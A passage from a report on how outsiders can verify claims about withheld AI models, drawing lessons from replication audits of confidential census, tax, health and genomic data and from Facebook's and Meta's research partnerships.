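| Query service: API | Black-box, or grey-box with a research API | Only on the developer's word | Partly; filters must be off, and results depend on prompting | Usually, subject to the contract |
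| Artificial data and validation server: build on a weaker model, run once | Usually black-box | Only on the developer's word | No; one run gives a lower bound | Yes, if both sides agree beforehand to publish whatever comes out |
| Certified third party: rerun the developer's test | Whatever the original test used | Yes, if the certifier receives the weights and records a hash | No; it repeats the developer's own elicitation | Only if the certifier may publish failures |
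| Joint research: work with the developer's staff | Up to white-box | Partly; the outsiders rely on insiders | Yes, probably better than anywhere else | Often only with the developer's consent |

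## Replication audits of research on restricted census, tax, health and genomic data

Economists have kept the best records of attempts to repeat findings made on restricted data. Some economics journals now rerun authors' code before publication, and some researchers have checked hundreds of published articles. Most of this work is reproduction, in which a checker runs the original code on the original data. A match confirms that the code produces the published tables, but not that the data were accurate, that the method was sensible, or that a new sample would give the same answer.

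### Restricted and open data compared

Herbert, Kingi and colleagues tried to reproduce articles from the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics*, a prominent journal with a data-sharing policy. They found only 25 to 43 per cent of the articles reproducible. They could not attempt 98 of the 303 articles they considered, because those relied on confidential or proprietary data.

A later audit got much better results. For *Reproducibility in Management Science* (2023), Fišar, Greiner and colleagues recruited more than 700 reviewers to check nearly 500 articles from the journal *Management Science*, which introduced a new policy on disclosing data and code in 2019. Where the reviewers had the data, software and hardware they needed, they fully or largely reproduced more than 95 per cent of the articles published under the new policy. But they could not get some or all of the data for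 29 per cent of articles. Across all articles, the share reproduced was 68 per cent.

The drop from 95 to 68 per cent arises mostly because every article with inaccessible data counts as a failure, although nobody has run its code. If reviewers can get the data for 71 per cent of articles and reproduce 95 per cent of those, they reproduce about 67 per cent of the total. The audit therefore measures how often restrictions prevent a check. Because it gives no reproduction rate for the restricted articles, it cannot show whether research on restricted data is less reliable.

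Access to the data is no guarantee of success either. In 2021 cascad, the French certification agency, reran the code of 168 research teams, all of which had answered the same six questions using the same 720 million financial transactions. The code gave exactly the original results only 52 per cent of the time, according to Pérignon, in *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility* (2024). Cascad had the raw data, so missing data can't explain the rest. Pérignon, who co-founded the agency, blames low reproduction rates in economics and finance mainly on missing materials and on bugs. ("Exactly the same" is also a harsher standard than "fully or largely", so the 52 and 95 per cent should not be compared directly.)

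Restrictions might still lower the quality of research indirectly, by making authors less careful. Vilhuber (2023), in *Reproducibility and Transparency versus Privacy and Confidentiality*, applies the economic idea of the threat of entry. A monopolist may behave well if a rival could easily enter its market, and a researcher may likewise take more care if somebody else could get the same data and run the same code. Vilhuber hypothesizes that one independent, unbiased checker may be enough. If he is right, a single outside evaluator with real access to a withheld model could improve a developer's announcements even if it checked only a few of them.

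### The American Economic Association's checks

Vilhuber was the first data editor of the American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes several leading economics journals. Under AEA policy, authors who use confidential data don't have to hand it over, but they must explain how others could get access, and their own access can't be exclusive. Vilhuber's team tests the explanation by trying to follow it. If the team can't get the data in time, it may look for a trusted third party who already has access.

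Between December 2020 and December 2021, the AEA team checked 415 manuscripts and sent 11 to third parties, sometimes for reasons unrelated to confidentiality. In 2021 it signed non-disclosure or data use agreements for 48 manuscripts, so it obtained access to data itself much more often than it delegated the check. *Best Practices for Reproducible Science*, a later presentation on the AEA's work, reports about a dozen third-party checks a year.

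Vilhuber's examples show how much the independence of these checks varied. For a paper on Mississippi prison records, the checker was a graduate student who had access to the data through the author. The student confirmed that the results were reproducible and corrected some minor problems, though Vilhuber concedes that the arrangement was not quite independent. For a paper using restricted location data from the US National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, his team ran the code and also had someone at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which holds the data, run it. For a paper using Swedish prison records, he had permission to work on a server in Sweden, but only while physically in Europe. His trip fell through during the Covid-19 pandemic, and he never ran the code. He reasonably counts this as proof that access was feasible, but it is not evidence that the paper's results were reproducible.

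To limit the author's influence, the American Economic Association's *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications* bars the checker from getting code or instructions directly from the author. The checker must rely on the README, the instruction file published with the code, and report any contact with the author. An evaluator of an AI model could follow the same rules. If it needs the developer's engineers to get a test working, it should tell readers, because the published description was evidently incomplete.

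These audits don't yield a simple success rate, because the AEA sends papers back to their authors with notes on what to improve. By the AEA Data Editor's count, the office has handled about 2,791 manuscripts and written 4,470 reports, or 1.6 per manuscript. A high final pass rate would partly reflect the data editor's own work, so the number of papers that passed the first time would be more useful. Similarly, if an AI developer corrects its scoring program after an evaluator complains, the evaluator should publish the scores from before and after the correction.

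There is less evidence from the American research data centres. In October 2021, 1,042 researchers were working there on active projects with Census Bureau data, so many people could in principle rerun one another's work. Vilhuber's team regularly verified results from Brazilian, German and some Scandinavian data, but he notes with some irony that its access to American data was more restricted. *Best Practices for Reproducible Science* lists the centres, with a question mark, among possible places for a system that certifies results.

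The centres keep the materials a checker would need. *Reproducibility when data are confidential* (Vilhuber, 2025) explains how a researcher can let later users, once the Census Bureau has approved them, work with the exact files behind an article. In one of its examples, the archive keeps project files for ten years. Parts of the code may also be secret, as they may be in an AI hacking test. For some American tax data, even the variable names are confidential, and the published program no longer runs if the author blacks them out. Vilhuber recommends moving the secret values into a separate file, which the program loads if it is there. The author can then publish the rest intact, and an approved checker only has to add the missing file. An AI developer could likewise publish a test's scoring program without the prompts if those are too dangerous to release.

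### Certification in France

France built a service for this purpose. In *Certify reproducibility with confidential data*, published in *Science* in July 2019, Pérignon, Gadouche and colleagues proposed that a trusted third party certify results based on confidential government data. Two of them ran cascad and CASD, so they were also announcing their own service.

*Research Reproducibility with Confidential Data*, by Gadouche, Hurlin and colleagues, gives an early description of the planned check. A referee who knew the author's software and an editor from the relevant field would examine each article and award a rating, with RRR as the highest. CASD's present terms mention only an accredited member of cascad's staff and a certificate. If CASD and cascad have dropped the field expert, the check is narrower, because that person might have noticed a strange choice of method.

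The reviewer works in a CASD environment separate from the one where the author did the research. The separation matters because an author's workspace fills up over the years with intermediate files, altered datasets and extra software, and code that runs there may depend on something the author has forgotten. According to *Increasing Trust in Research with Third-Party Reproducibility Certification*, the reviewer starts with a copy of the same raw data. CASD archives each check, so someone else could later review the reviewer's work.

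When cascad works for a journal, its report lists the steps taken, any problems and any discrepancies, and the journal's data editor decides whether the paper passes. Pérignon thinks this division of labor is crucial because a verifier may not know the standards of the field. He also reports that authors often find their own mistakes while preparing their files for the check, a benefit that a pass rate would not measure.

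CASD reports more than 30 certifications since the pilot, but it does not say how many articles failed or were withdrawn by their authors, so the success rate is unknown. Pérignon counts about 80 verifications since 2019 for journals run by the AEA and Britain's Royal Economic Society, but many of those papers used data that authors could share. He also cites a search that found 134 articles based on CASD data in 91 journals. A central certifier therefore makes sense, because each journal would otherwise need its own accreditation. But certified articles are probably a minority of those based on CASD data, and authors who volunteer for a check probably expect to pass.

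In HEC Paris' *Launch of the world's first public laboratory*, cascad's founders named trust as their biggest challenge. Cascad couldn't do any checks until the owners of the data trusted it, and the checks had little value unless journals trusted it too. It quickly won the data owners' trust, but its growth has been slower. Three years later, CASD's *Certifying reproducibility with confidential data* (2022) still described the procedure as being rolled out.

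### The French customs data

The most instructive check went wrong. The economist Paul Piveteau had written a paper on how exporting firms build up customers abroad, using detailed French customs records that he had obtained directly from the government many years earlier. By the time he sent his files to the AEA, the customs agency had agreed to provide its data through CASD. The AEA asked cascad to reproduce the paper there. AEA Data Editor's *When a reproducibility check turns into a replication exercise* tells what happened next. (Vilhuber, who wrote it, discloses that he chairs CASD's scientific advisory board.)

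Cascad could not reproduce even basic statistics. The agency had made CASD a new extract of its records, which was "subtly different in several dimensions" from Piveteau's. The checkers tried to adapt his code to the new structure, then asked him for help. Mostly through his efforts, they got the data cleaning and preparation steps working and ran most of the analysis.

Some results changed, though generally not substantially. Piveteau had estimated his model separately for wood exporters, but this version could not be estimated on the new extract. The exercise exposed what he called "numerical fragilities" in the algorithm. He described the problems in an appendix to the published article and put cascad's full report and replicated tables online.

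The reproduction failed in the strict sense, because nobody at CASD could run the original code on the original data, and no later researcher will be able to get Piveteau's extract. The team instead replicated the study on a slightly different dataset, which was in some ways more informative. A plain rerun would probably have matched his tables and left the algorithm's fragility undiscovered. The new extract showed that the main findings didn't depend on the particular file he received, and it gave later researchers a baseline they could apply to use.

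The replication was less independent than a normal check because the author did much of the work. It also used records of the same trade from the same agency, so it could not reveal errors the agency made in both extracts or show whether the model would fit another country.

An AI evaluator could easily end up in cascad's position if the developer offered only a newer checkpoint than the one it had announced. If the scores differed, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the announcement was wrong or the model had changed. This is easy to prevent. The developer should keep the announced checkpoint and the software that ran the test until somebody has checked the claim. A hash of the old weights is not much use once the developer has deleted them, just as Piveteau's code was not enough without his data extract.

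### Artificial data checked against the real records

The Census Bureau's artificial datasets offer a different kind of evidence, because researchers can run one analysis on both the imitation and the real records. Stanley and Totty (2024), in *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned?*, measured how often the two agree. Both work at the Bureau. They took the artificial version of SIPP, the household survey, carried out a range of analyses of people's earnings, and repeated them on the confidential file. Simple descriptions held up well, with a median error of 8 per cent. For regressions, which estimate how one thing varies with others, the median error was 24 per cent. The artificial data gave the same sign as the real data 79 per cent of the time. Their comparison of statistical conclusions, which also takes account of whether an estimate can be distinguished from zero, covered 94 estimates:

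| Artificial data compared with real data | Estimates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 59 | 63% |
| Missed a relationship present in the real data | 31 | 33% |
| Showed a relationship absent from the real data | 2 | 2% |
| Showed a significant relationship in the opposite direction | 2 | 2% |

Analyses of the artificial data often missed real effects but seldom found false ones. Relationships that the Bureau's statisticians did not build into the artificial records tended to be lost. For example, some economists estimate the value of schooling by using people's quarter of birth, which slightly affects how long they stay in school. This method failed on the artificial records because the Bureau's model for education did not use the official date of birth, so the link between birth date and schooling was lost. A simpler estimate of the value of schooling came out well. Analyses that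 followed the same person's earnings over time did poorly, probably because the statisticians had modelled each year's earnings rather than the changes between years.

Stanley and Totty expect future artificial data to at least match their figures, since better methods now exist. They may be right, but they mostly tested well-known relationships, which are presumably among the easier ones to preserve. Artificial data may not reproduce a surprising finding, because nobody would have thought to build it in.

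One validation request came from the economist Marianne Bertrand and two co-authors, who were studying the share of a couple's income that the wife earns. In several datasets they found a sharp break in the distribution at 50 per cent, the point where she starts to earn more than her husband. The artificial SIPP data showed no break, so they asked the Bureau to run their code on the confidential file, and the break reappeared. Vilhuber and Abowd (2015), in *Usage and outcomes of the Synthetic Data Server*, a preliminary draft, describe this as a success for both sides, because the researchers confirmed their finding and the Bureau learned of a flaw in its artificial data.

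Vilhuber and Abowd also measured how closely results matched across whole requests. Suppose the real data give a confidence interval (a range of plausible values) from *L* to *U*, and the artificial data give one from *L*\* to *U*\*. If the two intervals share a stretch of length *d*, the overlap is:

*J* = ½ × [*d* / (*U* − *L*) + *d* / (*U*\* − *L*\*)]

Identical intervals score 1 and intervals that do not touch score 0. If the real interval runs from 2 to 4 and the artificial one from 3 to 7, they share a length of 1, and *J* is ½ × (1/2 + 1/4), or about 0.38. Vilhuber (2024), in *Using containers for analysis validation at scale*, reports the average overlap for six requests from five users: 0.16, 0.10, 0.87 and 0.22 for the business data, and 0.49 and 0.39 for SIPP, so only the results that scored 0.87 came close to the real ones.

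By August 2015, only 5 of 79 projects using the artificial business data had requested validation, according to Vilhuber and Abowd's draft. Vilhuber reports that almost none of the published articles used results from the artificial data themselves, and he thinks authors were right to be hesitant. The artificial data did not replace the real records, but they worked well for developing code.

Even in this use, the code often failed when Bureau staff ran it. Some authors had typed in numbers from an earlier stage of the analysis, so the program reused values from the artificial data instead of recalculating them. Someone then had to debug the code by hand or send it back. Vilhuber's solution is the *container*, a single file that holds a program and all the other software it needs. The author can confirm that the container runs from start to finish on another computer before the agency runs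 it on confidential data.

An evaluator who develops a test on a public AI model and sends it to the developer of a withheld one should take the same precaution. Hard-coded values would be especially risky. If the evaluator set a time limit or scoring threshold to suit the weaker model, the test might run without errors on the stronger one but give a misleading score.

### Health records and genetic cohorts

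In health research, some of the most damaging doubts have been about whether outsiders could see the data at all. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published an international study of chloroquine and deaths from Covid-19, based on records held by the company Surgisphere. The authors arranged an independent review, but Surgisphere would not give the reviewers the full dataset. At the authors' request, *The Lancet* retracted the paper two weeks after publishing it.

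OpenSAFELY, the English system for analysing health records, makes researchers' code public, so anyone can read exactly how they defined a disease, which patients they excluded and what they adjusted for. Its public log also shows the order of events, so critics can check whether a team changed its definitions after an earlier run on the real records. Confirming the published numbers still requires someone with approval to rerun the code on the patients' records. But many disputes about medical studies concern choices of method, and for those the code may be more useful than the records.

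The system also allows limited replication. If a researcher runs the same program at both companies that hold the records and gets similar answers, the finding does not depend on one company's patients or way of recording illness, though it could still reflect something peculiar to England's health service.

Geneticists rely more on new samples than on rerunning the original analysis. When a study links a genetic variant to a disease, they normally look for the same link in another cohort, a separate group of people whose data may be held by a different institution. Controlled access need not hinder this, because each institution can analyse its own participants and share only the estimated effect and its standard error, which are enough for others to check whether the results agree. Vilhuber argues that the same is true in economics, where others can test a finding on different confidential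 datasets even if nobody can rerun the original study.

Version numbers in dbGaP, the American genetic archive, make reproduction easier because a newly approved researcher can get the same file. Separate applications and consent terms, however, make it harder to pool individual records from several cohorts. Even if results from different cohorts agree, they may be wrong or not apply to other people if all the participants have similar ancestry or every laboratory makes the same measurement error.

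Researchers who test a huge number of genetic variants and report the strongest will, on average, overstate its effect, because luck helped to put it at the top. Geneticists call this the winner's curse, and they expect the estimate to shrink in the next cohort even when the effect is real. AI developers who try many versions of a model and publish the best score have the same problem. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, each on a separate set of 100 tasks, and each version would solve half the tasks on average. The best of the ten will typically score about 58 per cent. An honest rerun of that version would then score around 50 per cent, and the drop would not show that anyone had cheated.

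### Rerunning a model whose answers vary

Cascad can look for exact matches because an economist's program, run properly, should give the same table every time. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the checker has to decide in advance how large a difference to tolerate.

If a model solves a share *p* of tasks on average, and two tests each use *n* fresh, independent tasks, the two scores should differ by no more than the following amount about 95 per cent of the time:

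1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a success rate of 70 per cent on 250 tasks, this comes to about 8 percentage points. An evaluator who got 55 per cent would therefore have grounds for disputing the developer's 70, but one who got 64 per cent would not.

A reproduction reuses the developer's tasks, so its score should come closer than this. It can differ only because the model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on another. If the model always solves 175 of the 250 tasks and never solves the other 75, every rerun will give exactly 70 per cent. If it has a 70 per cent chance on every task, reruns will vary as much as the formula allows. A checker who sees only the total score can't tell which is the case. With results for each task over several attempts, the checker could set a much tighter tolerance and catch smaller errors.

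The economists' experience with code and versions applies almost unchanged to models, but a matching result provides less assurance. When cascad finds that every number in a table is identical, it can be fairly sure that it has the right data and code. A model's score of 70 per cent could come from a different checkpoint that is about as good, so the evaluator has to establish the model's identity separately.

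## Case reports from data held by companies

A company that lets outsiders study its product usually has a lot to gain or lose from the results, unlike a census bureau that lets economists use its data. Facebook (now Meta) twice let academics study its influence on elections. Both times it supplied the evidence and faced the consequences of the findings, as an AI developer does when outsiders test its model.

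### Social Science One

Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded the first project in 2018, a few days after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily, 2019) describes the standoff they wanted to end, in which no company would give the same person both full access to its data and the freedom to publish. Employees and consultants can see everything but need permission to publish, while independent academics can publish whatever they like but don't get the data.

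The organisation Social Science One was designed to separate full access to Facebook's information from the freedom to publish. Senior academics on a commission would sign non-disclosure agreements, learn whatever they needed about Facebook's data and systems, and give up the right to publish from it. Other academics, chosen through peer review, would receive particular datasets and publish without Facebook's approval. The commission was supposed to certify that the data was legitimate, and it had to tell the public if Facebook broke the agreement. Eight charitable foundations paid for the research.

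On paper, this is better than what most AI evaluators get. Someone independent has inside knowledge and a duty to speak up.

The founders expected the first dataset to take about two months, but it took twenty. In *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, King and Persily mostly blame Facebook's increasingly cautious view of privacy law, along with the work of building systems that could share data safely. They thought Facebook was misreading the law, but acknowledged that Facebook, unlike them, had paid a $5 billion fine after Cambridge Analytica.

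By 2019 the project had a deadline at the end of September, after which it would close. Facebook released a dataset about two weeks before the deadline, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2019). The dataset listed 32 million web addresses, and Social Science One acknowledged that it covered only public sharing. A public statement that December, available on the Social Science Research Council's website, called this "light" version extremely limited in scientific value and said academics still had nothing close to adequate access.

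The fuller dataset arrived in February 2020 and covered 38 million web addresses, each shared publicly more than 100 times. It contained more than 10 trillion numbers on the kinds of people who had viewed, clicked and shared them. Facebook's announcement, *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research on social media’s impact* (Nayak, 2020), gave the number of researchers as 60, at 30 universities. Facebook had added random noise to the figures so that nobody could work out what any one person had done, and King and Persily's group wrote software to correct for the bias the noise would cause. The group also confirmed that Facebook had kept its promise not to choose the researchers or vet their findings.

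But the data was wrong. In August 2021 Facebook published a report on its most popular posts, and Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that it did not match the data Facebook had given researchers. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reports that the dataset covered only about half of Facebook's American users, those who engaged with political pages enough for Facebook to infer their politics. Facebook had told the researchers that it covered everyone. The company said the data for other countries did not appear to be inaccurate.

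Facebook called this a "technical error" (ETCentric, *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*). It apologised to about three dozen researchers on a monthly call (Washington Post, excerpted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*). Some researchers said they had lost months of work, and one apparently worried that Facebook was undermining them on purpose. Cody Buntain, a member of the group, told reporters that the group should have demanded more effort to show the data was valid (Smith, 2021, *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*).

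An ordinary user of the dataset compared it with a public report and found that half the country was missing. The commission had not caught this, although it existed partly to certify the data.

### What the missing users changed

Nobody has a full count of the affected papers, but three of them show how much damage the error did.

Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, compared Facebook's dataset with a representative sample of internet users from the research company Nielsen. Fake news received 2.5 per cent of clicks from Facebook in the Nielsen sample, but 10 per cent in Facebook's dataset. They attributed the difference to the dataset leaving out web addresses with fewer than 100 public shares, since fake news is shared publicly more often than other pages people see. After Facebook corrected the data, its figure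 fell to 7 per cent, still about three times Nielsen's.

This is also fairly good evidence against sabotage, since the error had made Facebook look worse than it was.

In their original paper, published about six weeks before Facebook's admission, Allen and colleagues tested their explanation by applying the 100-share cut to the Nielsen sample. If the cut explained the whole difference, the result should have been 10 per cent, but it was 7. They wondered whether another difference between the datasets, such as phone versus desktop use, explained the remaining gap. The cause turned out to be the missing users, and the two figures matched once the data were corrected.

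The second paper, *Cracking Open the News Feed* (Guess, Aslett and colleagues, 2021), found that people viewed articles from credible news sources over seven times more often than articles from low-credibility ones. When Guess and colleagues updated the paper with the full data in 2022, they reported that the faulty version had contained about 77 per cent of all shares and 59 per cent of all views. These proportions were nearly the same for credible and low-credibility sources, so comparisons between the two hardly changed, although the totals had been far too low. The damage done by the missing data therefore depended on the research question, and the researchers could not measure it until Facebook gave them that data.

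The third paper shows why the error was so hard to notice. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner (2021), in *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019*, had found that older and more conservative Americans were more likely to see potential misinformation. They had presented the paper only two weeks before they had to add a warning that it described half of American users. Their agreement with Facebook let them use the data only on Facebook's servers. The version they analysed in May 2021 had more records than Facebook's published description, and because they had no earlier copy, they could not verify what had changed. They had listed this as a limitation before anyone knew about the error. (Facebook also reviewed the paper for privacy problems before publication, much as developers review evaluators' reports, and asked for no changes.)

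An evaluator working on a developer's servers is in the same position as Bailey and colleagues. A secure environment that prevents copying also prevents visitors from keeping the evidence that would show whether the data or model had changed. Recording a hash of the file at each visit would let them detect changes without making the file easier to copy. It would not have revealed the missing users, though, because the file was incomplete from the start.

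### The 2020 election studies

Meta's second project was much more ambitious. Academics and Meta researchers ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 American presidential election, and planned 17 papers. In its announcement, Facebook (2020) promised that the teams would register their hypotheses in advance, publish in open-access journals and release data with identities removed, so that others could check the work. It also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, to observe the project and comment on it publicly.

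The academics chose the research questions and had the final say over the text. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* explains that Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and could not censor findings. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company and turned down temporary jobs there that would have given them the raw data.

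That last decision protected the academics' independence in one way but reduced it in another. Meta's staff handled individual users' records. The academics could check the code and watch over a shared screen as Meta's researchers ran an analysis, but they never had the data on their own computers.

Wagner observed the teams for more than 500 hours, including 350 online meetings, and did 41 interviews with members of the two teams. He concluded in *Science* that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project should not be a model for others because it had "independence by permission", which he said "is not independent at all" (quoted in Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*).

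Wagner explains his reasons most clearly in an interview (Hendrix, 2023, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*). Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team of academics had asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta had refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, one of the academics said the data would have been nice to have. A Meta researcher replied that they could have done network data, and that a different kind of network data was in use for another paper. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

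AI evaluators should expect the same problem. An evaluator might ask for a version of a model without safeguards, be told truthfully that there isn't one, and never learn that the developer has an earlier checkpoint that would do nearly as well. To know to ask for that checkpoint, the evaluator would need a list of what exists, which only an insider could write.

Meta also influenced the order of the papers. It recommended finishing the experiments first, and its researchers told Wagner that these were probably the least likely to show large effects. The order was reasonable, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal. But as a result, the first four papers, published in July 2023, led to many headlines suggesting that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, described the results in terms that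 both *Science* and Wagner thought went beyond the evidence. The academics stopped Meta from releasing his statement before the papers appeared.

None of this shows that the numbers were wrong, and Wagner didn't think they were. His interview is mostly about what Meta allowed the academics to ask and see. The next dispute was about changes Meta had been making to its product during the study.

### The news feed that changed during the experiment

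In one of the first four papers, researchers randomly gave some Facebook users a news feed with the newest posts first from 24 September to 23 December 2020, while a control group kept Facebook's normal algorithm. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. A reader could easily conclude that the algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

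However, Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm around the election, which it called "break-glass" measures, and some were meant to push untrustworthy news down the feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the paper did not mention these changes, even though they altered the control group's feed halfway through the study. Using a different dataset, they estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by around 24 per cent after the election, and concluded that temporary changes might explain a considerable part of the original result.

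A rough calculation gives an idea of how large that part could be. Suppose the 24 per cent drop was entirely due to Meta's changes and lasted from election day, 3 November, to the end of the experiment, which is 51 days out of 91. Let *x* be the untrustworthy share that the ordinary algorithm would have shown, relative to the newest-first feed. The average over the experiment was 1 − 0.409 = 0.591, so:

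*x* × (40 + 51 × 0.76) / 91 = 0.591

This gives *x* ≈ 0.68. On these assumptions, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown about 32 per cent less untrustworthy content, instead of 41 per cent. This is only a rough estimate, because the two datasets define untrustworthy content differently and a surge in false stories after the election could have hidden part of the effect of Meta's changes. The criticism seems right to methodologically minded readers, but it reduces the result without reversing it.

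The original paper is partly defensible because it acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Meta told *Science* that it had made the changes clear to the researchers at the time, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. If so, the paper left out changes that the researchers had been told about. *Science* did not correct the paper, but it published an editorial to give the criticism more prominence, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

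The argument was still going in late 2025. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two of the academics on the project, agreed that companies have too much power over access to data. But they strongly rejected the suggestion that they had let Meta control how they coded their variables, or had taken part in an effort to absolve it. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* objects to academics' reliance on the platform's own categories and notes that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency changes. The critics have the better case on the missing changes, since it is reasonable to want them listed in the paper even if the academics acted in good faith.

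Bagchi and colleagues point out that the researchers had registered their plans in advance, but Meta had not registered its changes. The public still does not know the exact timing and effects of most of those changes. A company that knew it was under study could improve its product during the study. An AI developer could likewise tighten a filter or switch to a newer checkpoint halfway through an evaluation, for good reasons or bad ones. Registering the evaluator's test plan does not prevent this, so the developer would have to commit to the version being tested and keep a dated log of every change to it.

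### When somebody else decides on requests

In medical research, companies such as Johnson & Johnson let academics at the YODA Project, based at Yale University, decide who may re-analyse data on individual patients from the companies' trials. Vivli, a non-profit platform, handles requests for data from trials run by many companies and universities. For YODA's first project, two teams re-analysed Medtronic's trials of a protein that surgeons use to make bone grow in spinal operations. In 2013 they reported little or no benefit to patients over an ordinary bone graft, a much less favourable result than the company-sponsored papers had given.

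An intermediary of this kind stops a company from refusing a request because the answer might embarrass it. In its election studies, Meta kept a narrower power to refuse. But the company running the trial still prepares the files, so the intermediary alone cannot guarantee that they are complete.

Companies register clinical trials publicly and submit the results to drug regulators, so a re-analyst can compare the number of patients in a company's file with the number on record. No similar outside record exists for a withheld model unless the developer creates one, for example by giving a regulator a hash of the weights and a list of checkpoints before announcing any results.

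Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act obliges designated services to give vetted researchers access to data. Burnat and Davidson scored 19 designated services against eight of the article's provisions, using the services' policies and documents up to late 2024, and studied four platforms closely. They found little formal provision for vetted researchers. X had announced a research service in January 2024 but had given no launch date by December. All four platforms gave commercial partners extensive access.

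Their survey measures what companies formally offered. It does not count how many researchers applied or what they received, and it ends about ten months before the detailed rules for vetted access took effect in October 2025, so it cannot show how well the full system works. Burnat and Davidson also argue that platforms restrict access as their reliance on AI grows, citing restrictions that each came within about six months of an AI launch. This is weak evidence because large platforms launch AI features all the time.

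In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let outsiders follow public posts. Allen and colleagues had used CrowdTangle's share counts as a second way to imitate the cut in Facebook's research dataset. A legal right to request a company's data is more useful when researchers have an independent source to compare the data with.

### OpenMined's pilots

OpenMined, a privacy software organisation, tried to speed up access by letting researchers ask questions about a company's data without seeing it. In 2023 it ran pilots with Twitter, LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion as part of the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments, companies and civil society groups formed after a terrorist attack in New Zealand.

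*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the Dailymotion pilot. Dailymotion loaded data on its videos onto a secure server, including how strongly its algorithm had recommended each one, and gave the researchers mock data for developing their code. The researchers proposed to test whether the algorithm favours sexually suggestive videos, and submitted their code with an explanation. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

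Because no data left the company, the pilot avoided the long legal review that had held up Social Science One, which is a real improvement. But Dailymotion chose what data to load and could veto any question, and the result was favorable to the company. If its staff had accidentally left out half the users, the researchers would have been even less likely to notice than Giglietto was, because he could look at his data.

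Beers and Toner note that in every deployment so far the owner could approve or deny all the questions, and they suggest that laws could compel companies to accept important ones. They also acknowledge that mechanisms to stop an owner from deleting records or swapping the audited model for another were still only planned. A later OpenMined trial used special hardware to prove which evaluation software had run, but that does not prove that the right data or model was loaded into it.

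### Ways to check what the company supplied

Companies and academics have tried several remedies. They have mostly made it easier to check the analysis.

Meta kept its promise to release data from the election studies. For example, it deposited *Engagement with Facebook Posts with Civic News URLs* (2023), which gives totals for each web address over the study period, with an archive at the University of Michigan. Outsiders have disputed what such figures mean. In a letter to *Science*, Messing argued that data on web addresses could not support one paper's claims about political segregation on Facebook, and the paper's authors published a response. But Meta produced the totals, so anyone who uses them has to assume that it added up the right records.

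Disclosing errors publicly works better. According to Meta's *Updates and differences in the datasets*, the company found two faults in a separate dataset on the targeting of political adverts. It published a description of them, corrected the May 2022 version and added columns to help researchers handle the problem. Researchers could then tell whether their work was affected. This kind of disclosure depends on the company finding the fault and choosing to announce it.

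Outsiders caught a serious error only by comparing the company's data with a second source. Giglietto used a public report. Allen and colleagues had an independent sample, and saw a discrepancy that they could not yet explain. Bagchi and colleagues made a similar comparison for the news feed, but their second source also came from Meta, so they would have had trouble noticing an error that affected both. That source was the web address dataset built for Social Science One, which had been corrected by then. They also report that Meta had not updated the dataset since 2022.

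Some researchers now run experiments without the company's cooperation. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (Tucker and Allen, 2025) discusses one that reordered the posts in people's feeds. The researchers control the change themselves, so they don't have to trust the company's account of it. The method works because researchers can recruit members of the public who use social media. It would also work for a chatbot on public sale, but not for a model that the developer keeps to itself.

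When a model is withheld, the closest thing outsiders have to a second source is evidence of what the model has done. For example, if a developer says its model found a flaw in a piece of software, the software's maintainers have their own records, which the developer does not control.

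## Evidence from published results, without access to the model

Outsiders without access to a withheld model can still examine its published results. This exposes none of the developer's weights, so giving evaluators access is justified only if it lets them verify something they can't verify from published results.

Published results are the best evidence when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand is tedious, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97. Factoring a number hundreds of digits long may take years of computing, but a computer can still multiply the factors in an instant. A software flaw is easy to check if the report includes an input that crashes the program, because anyone with a copy of the program can try it. A mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean is also easy to check, because Lean's software checks every step.

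An answer such as a factorisation can be checked without trusting whoever supplied it, which makes it excellent evidence for an existence claim (that something happened at least once). But because the check depends only on the answer, it can't show whether the answer came from a model, a mathematician or a lucky guess.

The cryptographer Matthew Green warns on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that formal proofs are very sensitive to how the theorem is stated. Proof-checking software confirms that the proof establishes the statement as written, but an expert often has to confirm that the statement matches the claim in the announcement.

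### The attack on HAWK

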